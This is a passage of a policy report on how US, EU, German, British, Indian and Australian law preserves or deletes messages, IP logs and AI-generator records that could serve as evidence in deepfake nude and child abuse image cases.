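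This may well be true, but most deleted chats could still be innocent. Suppose one user in 10,000 misuses the service and always deletes the evidence, while 10% of everyone else deletes chats for ordinary reasons. An order to keep deleted chats would then preserve the chats of about 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one. These numbers are invented, but any rule that kept everyone's deleted images to find the few that show abuse would have the same problem.

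Wang ordered a sampling exercise, which could show whether the deleted chats differed from the rest. The publishers cite it in a later court filing, but the public version blacks out the results.

Wang had said in May that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. It ended by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed on October 9, released OpenAI from the duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep:

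- the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK
- future chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

*New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris, attributes the European exception to privacy compliance. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that an American deleted that summer, while a French user's deleted chat should be gone. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access the data, which date from April to September. Its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, goes up to October 2026 and gives no date for deleting them.

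These deleted chats are separate from the 20 million conversations that Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers. That sample came from chats that users had kept and, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, excluded deleted and temporary ones. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang relied on: the small sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the data.

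In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI disobeyed the preservation order. They say that the company destroyed billions of consumer chats after the Times sued and kept deleting them after May 13. They also say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, about 5% of it, because of those deletions. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The motion's broadest claim, that OpenAI took no steps to comply, is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, in which both sides refer to data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order.

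Lawyers call this a preservation order, but it worked like a data retention law because it applied to everyone on the affected services. It went further than most of those laws, since it required the full content of conversations to be kept and had no end date.

### What investigators and victims reply

Investigators complain mainly that they have too little time. A detective has a day to get a warrant before Snapchat deletes an opened Snap, which is hardly possible when no adult has seen the picture.

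Families of young people who died after buying drugs through Snapchat argue in lawsuits against Snap that disappearing messages attract dealers because the evidence is deleted automatically. That motive is plausible, but it does not establish how many sales the feature causes or how many prosecutions it prevents.

The comparison with talking in person is also weaker for pictures than for words. A rumour about a girl fades, and people can doubt it, but a realistic nude passed around a bus is hard to doubt. People may still believe what they think they saw after the picture is deleted, which is when she most needs proof.

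This dispute is partly about facts. The leaks, the subpoenas and the failed search at Sixth Ward all happened. How many abuse cases collapse because a company deleted an image is also a factual question, but a handful of examples on either side cannot settle it. Other parts of the dispute are about principle. Someone who believes that people should be able to talk without creating a record would still believe it if no database ever leaked, and a victim's claim to justice does not depend on how many other victims there are.

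Preserving only the data in a reported account avoids much of the conflict, if the report comes in time. OpenAI's lawyers told the New York court in May 2026 that the company holds material for 30 days even when it is marked for deletion. A family who knew that someone had made a picture with a tool that keeps data that long would have about a month to get the records preserved, far longer than for an opened Snap.

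## What must US companies keep, and what must they delete?

US federal law does not require a messaging company to keep its users' messages for any set time. A company can delete opened messages within a day or store every message for ten years without breaking a federal rule on retention. The duties that do exist begin when police send a request, the company learns of apparent child abuse material, a victim asks for an image to be removed, or someone sues. By then the company may already have deleted the messages. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* states that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps no data for police unless it receives a valid request before the user deletes the content.

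### Preservation requests

Section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, lets police and other government agencies require a provider to preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" while they seek a court order or other legal process. Congress added the provision in 1996. The officer needs no judge's approval and does not have to give a reason. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the officer renews the request.

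Parents and victims cannot use this section. Snap and Meta honour requests from law enforcement, and Meta does not answer letters from anyone else, so a family has to persuade an officer to make the request.

Snap will try to preserve "any available" records for accounts the officer correctly identifies, but only within the dates the officer gives, so a request with the wrong dates may preserve nothing useful. If the officer has only a phone number or an email address, Snap will look for the account "with varying degrees of success".

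A preservation request covers what the company has when the request arrives, so it cannot recover a Snap that the company has already deleted. The account's owner can still use the account and delete things from it, but the company keeps its separate copy. The request probably does not cover later messages. Prosecutors in a Nevada case, *United States v. King*, described the result as a "snapshot" of the account. An officer who expects a boy to send more pictures should send another request.

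Preservation does not let the officer see anything. What police need next depends on what they want:

- A subpoena gets the account holder's name and address, login times, IP addresses and means of payment.
- A court order gets other records that are not content, such as message headers. Police must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
- A warrant gets the messages and pictures themselves.

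The statute still lets police get some content without a warrant if they notify the user, for example content more than 180 days old. Meta requires a warrant for all stored content. For end-to-end encrypted chats, it can supply message logs and IP data but not the messages.

Section 2703(f) applies to companies that carry electronic communications and to "remote computing services", which store or process data for customers. Snap is clearly covered. A nudify website that processes its customers' photos might count as a remote computing service, but this is less certain. An operator abroad may also ignore a preservation request.

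### Is it a seizure?

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Internet Preservation and the Fourth Amendment*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Orin Kerr argues that police violate the amendment when they have an account copied without any suspicion. He reasons that a provider acts for the government when a statute compels it to copy an account, and that the copying is a seizure because the user loses control of the copy. In his view, the government therefore needs a good reason at the start, typically probable cause, and must get a warrant within a reasonable time.

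The practice is common. In *Nevada Magistrate Judge Recommends Rejecting Internet Preservation Challenge*, another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr estimates that providers copied the accounts of about 1 in 820 adults for the government in 2019. The ACLU describes a case in which investigators took nine months to return with a warrant, longer than the two 90-day periods combined.

Courts have so far rejected Kerr's argument:

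- In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that preservation requests to Yahoo were not a seizure. They did not meaningfully interfere with the defendant's possession of his data, and the government could not see the data without further legal process. RCFP, a press-freedom group, described this as the only federal appeals ruling on the question at the time.
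- In *King* (2023), a magistrate judge in Nevada recommended the same result for accounts on Omegle and TextNow. The judge added that the companies were only doing what the statute required, and that the user had never had sole control of the data.
- In *United States v. Dallmann* (2024), a federal court in Nevada held that Google was not a government agent when it preserved a Gmail account.
- In *United States v. Colbert* (2024), a federal court in Kansas also found no violation.

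Kerr replies that a request a company must obey is an order. This seems right, since Google had no reason of its own to copy the account. It is less clear whether the copying is a seizure. The user can still use the account but can no longer destroy what was in it, and the purpose of the request is to prevent that destruction.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on preservation. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held that police conducted a search when they collected phone location data from Google after a robbery. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In *A surprisingly hopeful sign for privacy rights from the Supreme Court*, Crockford (2026) reads a passage by Justice Elena Kagan as a hint that the Court may also give more protection to email stored in the cloud.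 That would support Kerr's argument, but *Chatrie* concerned data that police had obtained, whereas a preserved account stays with the company until police get legal process.

Few defendants raise the issue, partly because, as Kerr points out, prosecutors don't normally disclose that a company preserved an account. When defendants have raised it, prosecutors have sometimes avoided a ruling by using only what was still in the account when the warrant arrived. They may lose little evidence that way with an email account, but a Snapchat account may be almost empty by then.

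If the courts agreed with Kerr, their rulings could therefore greatly affect deepfake cases, depending on how much suspicion they required. At Sixth Ward, the girls were repeating what boys had told them, which might not have amounted to probable cause. But they named particular students and described a particular act, so an officer could probably have met a lower standard such as reasonable suspicion.

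### Reports of child sexual abuse material

A company's duty is much stronger when the image appears to be CSAM. *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after getting "actual knowledge" of it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current section, providers have no duty to monitor or scan what users send. A provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, or $600,000 and $850,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users.

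The company's report also acts as a preservation request. No officer has to send anything. Until 2024 the company had to keep the reported contents for 90 days, which could run out before police had read the report. The REPORT Act, or in full U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), raised this to one year. It also:

- allows a company to keep the contents for longer, if the aim is to reduce child sexual exploitation
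- requires companies to store them in line with a federal cybersecurity framework, which should reduce the risk of leaks
- extends the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement.

The duty can cover fabricated images, because federal law treats a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct as child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM. Techdirt reported that police arrested several people in 2026 for using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make CSAM, and that some of the arrests followed reports to NCMEC by the social network X.

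Many deepfake cases still fall outside section 2258A. A fake nude of an adult does not trigger it. A company also does not have to report a private image that no one has reported to it and its systems have not detected, because it has no actual knowledge of the image. A nude picture of a child is not always sexually explicit under the federal definition, so a company might remove it under its own rules without having to report it.

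If a mother reports directly to NCMEC or the police, the messaging company has no duty to preserve anything under this section, because it has not made a report itself. When the company does report, it must preserve the contents of the report and other reasonably accessible files that may give context about the reported material or person. These files may not cover the whole account, so a detective who wants everything should still send a request under section 2703(f).

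Under the REPORT Act, a person who was a minor in an image can now send NCMEC a copy without facing a lawsuit or criminal charge for making the report, unless they acted negligently or in bad faith. The same protection covers a parent, guardian or lawyer. It also covers some professionals whom federal law requires to report abuse, but it does not clearly cover a teacher at an ordinary public school.

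### Removal within 48 hours

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on May 19, 2025, is the main federal law on nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). It created a criminal offense and a duty to remove images.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a recognisable person online. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent to its publication, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a fake of a minor, they must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime,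 which covers sextortion with an invented picture. The Act leaves CSAM to other federal laws.

Making a fake is not an offence under the Act, and sending one privately may not be either, because the Act does not define "publish". A court could decide that sending an image to one other person in a direct message does not count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), although a federal court once read the term to include Twitter's direct messages in a case about a different law. It is also unclear whether sending a Snap to six friends would count.

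The crime does not cover reasonable, good-faith disclosures to police, or disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown. A student who sends a fake to a counselor to help the victim should be safe from this charge, but the exception does not apply to charges under CSAM or state laws.

The duty to remove images took effect on May 19, 2026. A victim, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request with enough information to find the image. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part, says in its business guidance that the duty can cover messaging apps and that victims do not need an account to make a request. The FTC also suggests hashing removed images to prevent people from uploading them again.

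This process works best for a post the victim can point to. The girls at Sixth Ward had never seen the pictures and did not know which accounts had sent them, so they could hardly have told Snapchat where to find them. There is also some doubt about whether the removal duty covers fakes, because that part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal part treats digital forgeries separately. The Congressional Research Service sets out both readings. The FTC treats fakes as covered, which fits the Act's definition of a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

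### Does anyone have to keep a copy?

Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the FTC's guidance requires a platform to save an image before removing it. A platform could remove a fake nude of an adult on the day of the request, destroy the only copy it had, and still comply with the Act.

The Act does not seem to forbid keeping a copy. It protects platforms that in good faith disable access to an image as well as those that remove it, so a platform could probably disable access and store a secure copy for police. But platforms have little reason to do this, since holding such images is risky and the penalties are for removing them too slowly.

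Some records may survive anyway. The FTC says platforms should give each removal request a number, so that the victim, the platform and police can be sure they are discussing the same image. An officer could quote the number in a preservation request. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) advises platforms to keep records of every removal request and what they did about it. That advice is meant to help companies protect themselves, and a log showing when a platform removed an image would not show what the image contained.

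Victims get little warning of this. The FTC advises them to report the image to the platform and then create a digital fingerprint of it at StopNCII.org by selecting the image on a phone or computer. The second step requires a copy, but the FTC does not suggest saving one before the platform removes the image. An adult victim would do better to follow the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's advice and save the evidence first.

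### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints on the day the removal duty took effect. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Snapchat, Meta and X, to remind them of the deadline. The day after the duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The letters could help victims, but a nudify service that complies by deleting an image may also delete the best evidence of who ordered it.

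The Justice Department enforces the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. When Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarized enforcement, the department had one conviction and had recently announced two arrests. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from the campaign group NCOSE, also reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act. Seizing a domain takes over a site's address but does not by itself provide its customer records.

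On September 23 the FTC was still asking the public to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). None of these announcements mentions a fine against a platform, so it is too early to tell how strictly the FTC will interpret "reasonable efforts".

### A company's own messages

Companies have a broader duty to keep their own messages when they face an investigation or a lawsuit. Once that duty begins, an employee who lets a relevant chat disappear may be destroying evidence. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC changed their standard preservation letters and subpoenas to mention ephemeral messaging explicitly. Foley's *Disappearing Messages, Unofficial Communications Platforms and Ever-Increasing Scrutiny by Regulators* reports a Justice Department official's warning that failing to produce such messages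 could lead to obstruction charges.

An executive at a messaging company may have to turn off the auto-delete timer on her own chats while the company continues to delete its customers' messages. Her chats are treated differently because a regulator or court is already examining something she or her company did, which is not true of most customers.

The duty to preserve evidence can cover customers' data when that data is the evidence, as it did for OpenAI in the New York Times case. It does not normally apply to a company outside the dispute. If a family sues a school over deepfakes, the school must keep its staff's messages about them, including any on Signal, but the lawsuit alone does not require Snapchat to keep the pupils' messages.

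### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a boy sends six friends a fake nude on Snapchat on the afternoon of Monday, October 5, 2026, and the last of them opens it at 5 p.m. Someone reports it to Snap on Wednesday, and a detective sends Snap a preservation request on Friday afternoon. What survives depends on who is in the picture and whether anyone saved it.

| What happened | Does the company still have the picture? | What the law preserves | Until |
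|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saved the Snap | Probably not after 5 p.m. on Tuesday | The boy's account records, under section 2703(f) | January 7, 2027, or April 7 if the detective renews |
| A friend saved it in the chat and reported it. It shows a girl of 15, and Snap reports it as CSAM the same day | Yes | The contents of Snap's report and related files that give context, under section 2258A | October 7, 2027 |
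| A friend saved it in the chat and reported it. It shows an adult teacher | Yes, unless Snap or the users have deleted it before Friday's request | Whatever Snap still has, under section 2703(f) | January 7, 2027, or April 7 if the detective renews |
| The boy also posted the picture of the teacher on Instagram, and she asked Meta at 9 a.m. on Wednesday to remove it | Only if Meta kept a copy when it took the post down, which it had to do by 9 a.m. on Friday | Nothing under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Section 2703(f) covers any copy Meta has left, if the detective writes to Meta too | January 7, 2027, or April 7 if the detective renews |

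If nobody saved the Snap, Wednesday's report gives Snap an account name and an accusation, but no picture. Friday's request may still preserve a record that the boy's account sent something to six others on Monday. A request on Tuesday morning would probably have preserved the picture too, if anyone had known about it by then.

The teacher is worse off than the girl, because Meta has no duty to report the teacher's picture to NCMEC and her own removal request may destroy the evidence. She could avoid losing it by asking the police to send Meta a preservation request before she asks for removal, or on the same day. Waiting for the police would leave the picture online for longer, and she may reasonably decide that getting it down matters more than proving who posted it.

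## How far do other countries compel retention, and does it solve more crimes?

Many countries go further than the United States and require companies to retain data. These laws nearly always cover metadata rather than content, so they would not make Snapchat keep a fake nude, but they could help police find the person behind an anonymous account. The European Union has argued over such laws for two decades, and its highest court has set most of the limits on them.

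### Four rulings in ten years

In 2006 the EU passed a directive requiring every member state to make phone and internet companies keep records for between six months and two years. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, the records had to show the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, the device that sent it, and the location of any mobile phone.

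The Court of Justice of the European Union struck the directive down in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The court accepted that governments may require some retention to fight serious crime, but objected that the directive covered everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and set no clear limits on who could see the data. The ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws that carried out the directive, and several governments kept theirs.

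Two of those national laws, from Sweden and Britain, reached the Court in *Tele2 Sverige* (December 2016). The Court held that a country may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. The country may order targeted retention, limited to certain people or places, for example. Police must normally get approval from a court or an independent body before they see the data.

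*La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020) kept that ban but added exceptions. A state that faces a genuine and serious threat to national security may require providers to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. States may also require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime, and may order preservation, which Europeans call a "quick freeze". In 2022 the Court applied the same rules to Germany's law, which required providers to keep most traffic data for ten weeks.

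The 2024 ruling, a second *La Quadrature du Net* case, concerned the French agency that pursues online copyright piracy. The Court allowed general retention of IP addresses to identify suspects in ordinary crimes too, as long as nobody can use the stored data to draw detailed conclusions about people's private lives. Companies must therefore keep the addresses in "watertight separation" from their other data. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that lawyers disagree about whether the ruling changes the Court's doctrine or applies only to the French scheme.

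### Why IP addresses get lighter treatment

Traffic and location data can reveal a good deal about a person without anyone reading her messages. They might show that a woman phoned a cancer clinic twice on Monday, then her sister, and that her phone spent Tuesday morning at the clinic. An internet provider's log of IP addresses might show only that customer 4471 had a certain address from 2:02 p.m. to 7:30 p.m., not which sites the customer visited or whom they wrote to.

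The entry becomes useful when police have the IP address from another source, such as Snap's record of a login. The Court also accepted that the IP address may be the only way to find a suspect in an online crime.

Combining the provider's log with the records of many websites could reveal a person's whole life online, which is why the Court had earlier treated storing IP addresses as a serious intrusion. Its 2024 ruling depends on companies and authorities actually keeping the data apart. M. Rojszczak, a critic cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, thinks the Court took too little account of how easily authorities can combine data.

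The distinction may not last. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, gave a non-binding opinion on a Belgian retention law. He would extend the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). A country could then require companies to keep everyone's data if technical barriers stopped anyone from combining the different types. He still found that Belgium's law went too far, because it imposed no such barriers and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long.

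### The EU's stalled replacement

The EU has had no common retention rule since 2014. Austria and Slovenia have no general duty to retain traffic data, while Spain requires retention for 12 months. In practice, Italy requires six years for investigations of organised crime and terrorism. Most governments would like an EU rule of about one year.

The European Commission began consulting on a new data retention law in May 2025, according to the *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, recorded the Commission's plan to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission also suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July the European Parliament's research service reported that the Commission had not published the results.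 It added that the prospects for a law looked less certain because at least one influential government had reservations (EPRS, 2026).

A new law could matter for disappearing messages if it covered messaging apps as well as phone companies, as the Commission's expert group wants. An app might then have to record that one account sent a photo to six others. Signal would find this especially hard because its "sealed sender" feature hides the sender's identity from the company. EDRi compares a duty to log that information to a requirement to build a backdoor.

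### Germany's three-month plan

Germany has not applied its retention law since 2017. In June 2026 the government sent parliament a replacement, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Internet access providers would have to record which customer had which public IP address, and when, to the second, and keep the record for three months. Where several customers share an address, the record would include port numbers. The bill would forbid providers from using this power to store the content of communications or the sites and services that customers use.

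The bill would also let prosecutors order companies to preserve traffic data for up to three months, and a court could extend the order by up to three more. The order would not cover pictures, which a preservation request in the United States does cover.

Another provision suits deepfake cases better. When police already know what a suspect sent through a messaging app, perhaps because a recipient showed them, they could ask the app for any IP address and port it had stored for that person. They would not have to show that the offence was serious, which could matter because many sexual deepfakes of adults carry modest sentences.

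The bill was still before parliament in mid-November. Experts disagreed sharply about it at a hearing on October 7, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by a small party that opposes the bill, quotes several of them. Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said the three-month period was plucked out of thin air. He also objected that police could identify the person behind an IP address even when investigating an insult. They would need an initial suspicion, but not a judge's approval. The government plans neither a separate evaluation of the retention rule nor an expiry date.

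### Evidence orders across borders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a company's representative in another. A production order gives the company ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order requires it to preserve the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. If the authority confirms in that time that it has started a request for the data, the company must keep the data for as long as the request requires.

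The regulation covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU, including Snap and, in principle, a nudify website with European customers. But an operator that hides its identity is unlikely to respond.

Police can use a production order in any criminal case if they only want to identify a user. To get content, they generally need an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, although child sexual abuse offences qualify whatever the sentence. The EU's directive on violence against women requires countries to set a maximum sentence of at least one year for sharing a sexual deepfake. If a country sets the maximum at one year, police there may be able to get the name behind an account that shared a fake nude of an adult, but not the picture.

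Neither e-Evidence order requires companies to collect data in advance. The Commission's expert group therefore concludes that e-Evidence needs a retention law to support it, while EDRi concludes that the orders and the data companies keep for their own business are enough. Who is right depends largely on how often the data is already gone when police ask for it.

### Britain, India and Australia

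Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give individual telecommunications operators notices to keep specified metadata for up to 12 months, if a judicial commissioner approves. Operators must normally keep these notices secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular messaging app has received one.

Britain has a separate rule for preserving data when a child dies. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death can notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom must then order the relevant online services to keep, for a year, what they hold about the child's use of them. This could preserve evidence of sextortion that the family didn't know about.

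India comes closest to requiring a company to keep the picture itself. When a platform removes unlawful content after a complaint, the Information Technology Rules of 2021 require it to preserve the content and associated records for investigators for 180 days, or longer if a court or authorised agency requires it. The rules let people complain about intimate images of themselves, including artificially altered ones. A platform that took down a fake nude of an adult in India would therefore have to save a copy, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require in the United States. The rule does not stop an app from deleting messages on a timer when nobody has complained.

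Australia's Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 requires phone companies and internet providers to keep metadata for two years, but not the content of communications or customers' web browsing histories. The duty applies to carriers and internet providers with infrastructure in Australia, so it generally doesn't cover foreign messaging apps. A detective in Sydney could probably link an old IP address to a household, but would still depend on Snap for a record of who received a Snap.

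### The Max Planck comparison

Governments defend retention by pointing to crimes it would solve. The best-known test of that claim is a 2011 study for the German government by the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg. Germany had required six months' retention from 2008, and from 2009 for internet providers, until its Constitutional Court struck down the law in March 2010. The researchers examined clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes for which police identify a suspect, from 1987 to 2010. They found no sign that the end of retention had changed these rates. Switzerland, which had required retention for about ten years, did not have systematically higher rates than Germany either. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computing society, links to the study in its comments on the current bill.

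The study is evidence against any claim that retention raises clearance rates for crime in general, but it is much weaker evidence about crimes that happen entirely online. The duty applied to German internet providers for only 14 months, and solving most recorded crimes, such as shoplifting, never depended on their logs. Police could have solved several hundred more internet cases without visibly changing the national rate. Switzerland also differs from Germany in its policing and in how it counts crimes.

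Clearance rates are also flawed for image abuse because they leave out some unsolved cases. According to the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, when it cannot identify anyone from a tip about child abuse images, it passes the case to prosecutors to close, and the case never enters the crime statistics. If police received 100 tips and identified a suspect in 75, the statistics would show 75 cases, all solved. Losing more IP addresses could therefore leave the clearance rate unchanged or even raise it.

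### Tips that led nowhere

The most useful numbers come from two analyses of NCMEC tips in the BKA's *Erforderliche Speicherfristen für IP-Adressen* (2023), a paper on how long providers need to keep IP addresses.

In the first, BKA staff checked by hand 1,000 tips that had arrived around the turn of 2022 and appeared to involve a crime. Of these, 984 came with an IP address. Staff traced the address to a customer's connection in 41% of the tips. About 34% of the addresses were no longer in the provider's records, and 24% were unusable for other reasons, such as a missing port number. Staff traced another 34% of the tips through phone numbers and email addresses, for a total of about 75%. In 2022 the BKA sent some 20,000 tips to prosecutors for closure because it could not identify a suspect.

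In the second analysis, the BKA measured how old the IP addresses in 66,074 tips from 2022 were when the tips arrived. It then calculated how many would still have been on file if every provider had kept them, with port numbers, for a set time.

| Storage period for every provider | Share of tips with the address still on file | Tips too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 65,867 |
| 3 days | 32.1% | 44,866 |
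| 7 days | 76.3% | 15,649 |
| 14 days | 84.5% | 10,250 |
| 21 days | 88.4% | 7,637 |
| 26 days | 90.2% | 6,449 |

Keeping IP addresses for a week would have been enough to trace three-quarters of the tips. Three of Germany's largest providers told the BKA that they already kept addresses for up to seven days, yet staff could trace only 41%. The two figures come from different samples and are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the loss came from uneven storage and missing port numbers. Requiring all providers to keep this data for a short period might have fixed most of that.

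The BKA concluded that two to three weeks of retention would usually be enough for the most likely cases, including urgent terrorist threats. It expected to need longer for organised crime, cybercrime and complex child abuse investigations, where police often discover an address late, but it published no comparable figures for those cases. The government's three-month period therefore rests mainly on police experience. The government acknowledges in the bill that the German states could not say how many more lookups they would have made under such a rule.

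The gain could still be large. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that Holger Münch, the BKA's president, expects three months' retention to raise the share of tips that identify a suspect from 75% to 95%. At 2022's level of 89,844 relevant tips, that would mean about 18,000 more tips with a suspect each year, though the estimate comes from an agency that wants the law.

Identifying a suspect does not necessarily solve the crime, however. The provider's log leads only to the customer, who may share the connection with family or lodgers. The BKA counted these leads but did not track whether they ended in charges or convictions. It also warned that a VPN, which hides a user's own address, or a public Wi-Fi network usually defeats the method, though it thought this affected few tips.

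Staff time may become the tighter limit, because longer retention gives the BKA more people to investigate without adding investigators. The BKA received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, according to a joint release with the interior ministry and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Heise online describes its officers as already overwhelmed.

### Broader evidence

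The BDK (2026), a German detectives' union, argues that investigations have failed because digital traces were gone before officers could act. The BKA's figures support this for tips about child abuse images. Beyond those tips, the evidence is thin. Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a digital rights group, told a parliamentary committee that no independent study linked storage length to investigative success. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police could not supply reliable figures on how many cases had depended on metadata, although some interviewees thought it had helped.

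Police requests are a poor measure of how useful retention is. In figures member states gave the Commission for a 2011 review, about 70% of the data police asked for was at most three months old, and about 90% at most six months old. But officers seldom ask for data they know has been deleted, so requests partly reflect the law already in force. The 2020 study found signs of this. Police most often asked for data up to a year old where retention was compulsory, and for data three to six months old where it was not.

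Mildebrath and González Vidal also summarise a 2026 academic study of 11 EU countries, covering 2000 to 2019. It found that overall crime fell significantly after a country introduced data retention. The effect appeared only after at least a year and then grew. The study attributes the fall to people committing fewer crimes because they felt watched, rather than to arrests and prosecutions.

If that is right, it is an argument for retention, but it does not support the claim that retention helps police solve crimes. Image abuse is a small part of total crime, so a fall in the total does not show whether image abuse fell. Comparisons of this kind can also be skewed by anything else that changed in the same countries at about the same time, and many of those countries introduced retention together because of the 2006 directive. The deterrent may also be weak for a 13-year-old who has never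 heard of the law.

In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that the value of tracing phone traffic "has not been demonstrated by any empirical data", but said it had "no doubt" that the value could be considerable.

### An address without a picture

In every tip the BKA analysed, somebody had already reported the material to NCMEC. Police knew the account but not who was behind it. The figures therefore don't measure how many cases fail because the image disappeared before anyone reported it, which was the fear at Sixth Ward.

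Suppose an anonymous Snapchat account sends a fake nude of a Munich schoolgirl to her classmates on Monday, November 2, 2026, and the last of them opens it that evening. On Wednesday her father goes to the police, who send Snap a production order for the account's IP addresses. Snap takes the full ten days allowed and replies on November 14. If the sender's internet provider deletes its IP address records after seven days, it will have deleted Monday's record on November 9.

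A preservation order would not have saved that entry, because until Snap replied, the police did not know which provider to send it to or which customer to name. The BKA makes the same argument against relying on a quick freeze to identify unknown suspects. Under Germany's bill, the provider would keep the record until early February, so the officer could find out which household the account had connected from.

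The picture would probably have left Snap's servers by Tuesday evening, unless someone had saved or reported it. The provider's log would show only that a customer was online, not that they sent a photo. But it could lead police to a phone that still holds the image or the nudify tool, if they get there before the sender deletes them.

Even that help makes little difference when classmates already know who sent the picture, as at Sixth Ward. India's 180-day rule would help girls in that position more than Germany's bill would, but only if someone complained while the platform still had the picture.

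## What do AI providers know about who made an image?

In the Munich example, a login record would lead the police to a household at best. If the sender made the fake with an AI service that runs on a company's servers, that company may know far more, because it had to receive the girl's photo and an instruction and send back the result. The police's chance of learning who requested the picture depends on how much of this the company recorded and how long it keeps the record.

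### What a hosted generator can record

A hosted generator runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log most of what happens between the upload and the download.

| Record | What it can help to establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account name, email address, phone number | Who ordered the image | People can open accounts under false names |
| IP address and time | Which connection the order came from | Leads to a household, or nowhere if the user had a VPN |
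| Payment details | A real name | Free services have none |
| Prompt, the user's written instruction | What the user wanted | May not name the victim |
| Uploaded photo | Whose picture the user altered | The operator may delete it after processing |
| Output | That AI made the image | The operator may delete it too |
| Safety flags, the results of automatic checks on requests | Earlier attempts that the service refused | Miss any request that fools the checks |

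The uploaded photo and the output are most useful together. A provider that kept both could help a victim prove that a nude is fake by showing the clothed original next to the picture its model made from it seconds later.

The prompt matters more in some countries than in others. The Louisiana boys faced charges for disseminating images, so prosecutors did not need to know what anyone had typed. In the UK, it has been an offence since February 6, 2026 to intentionally create an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, unless the creator or requester reasonably believes that the victim consents. The offence also covers asking for an image that includes or leaves out something in particular, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A log of prompts could prove such a request even if nobody found the image.

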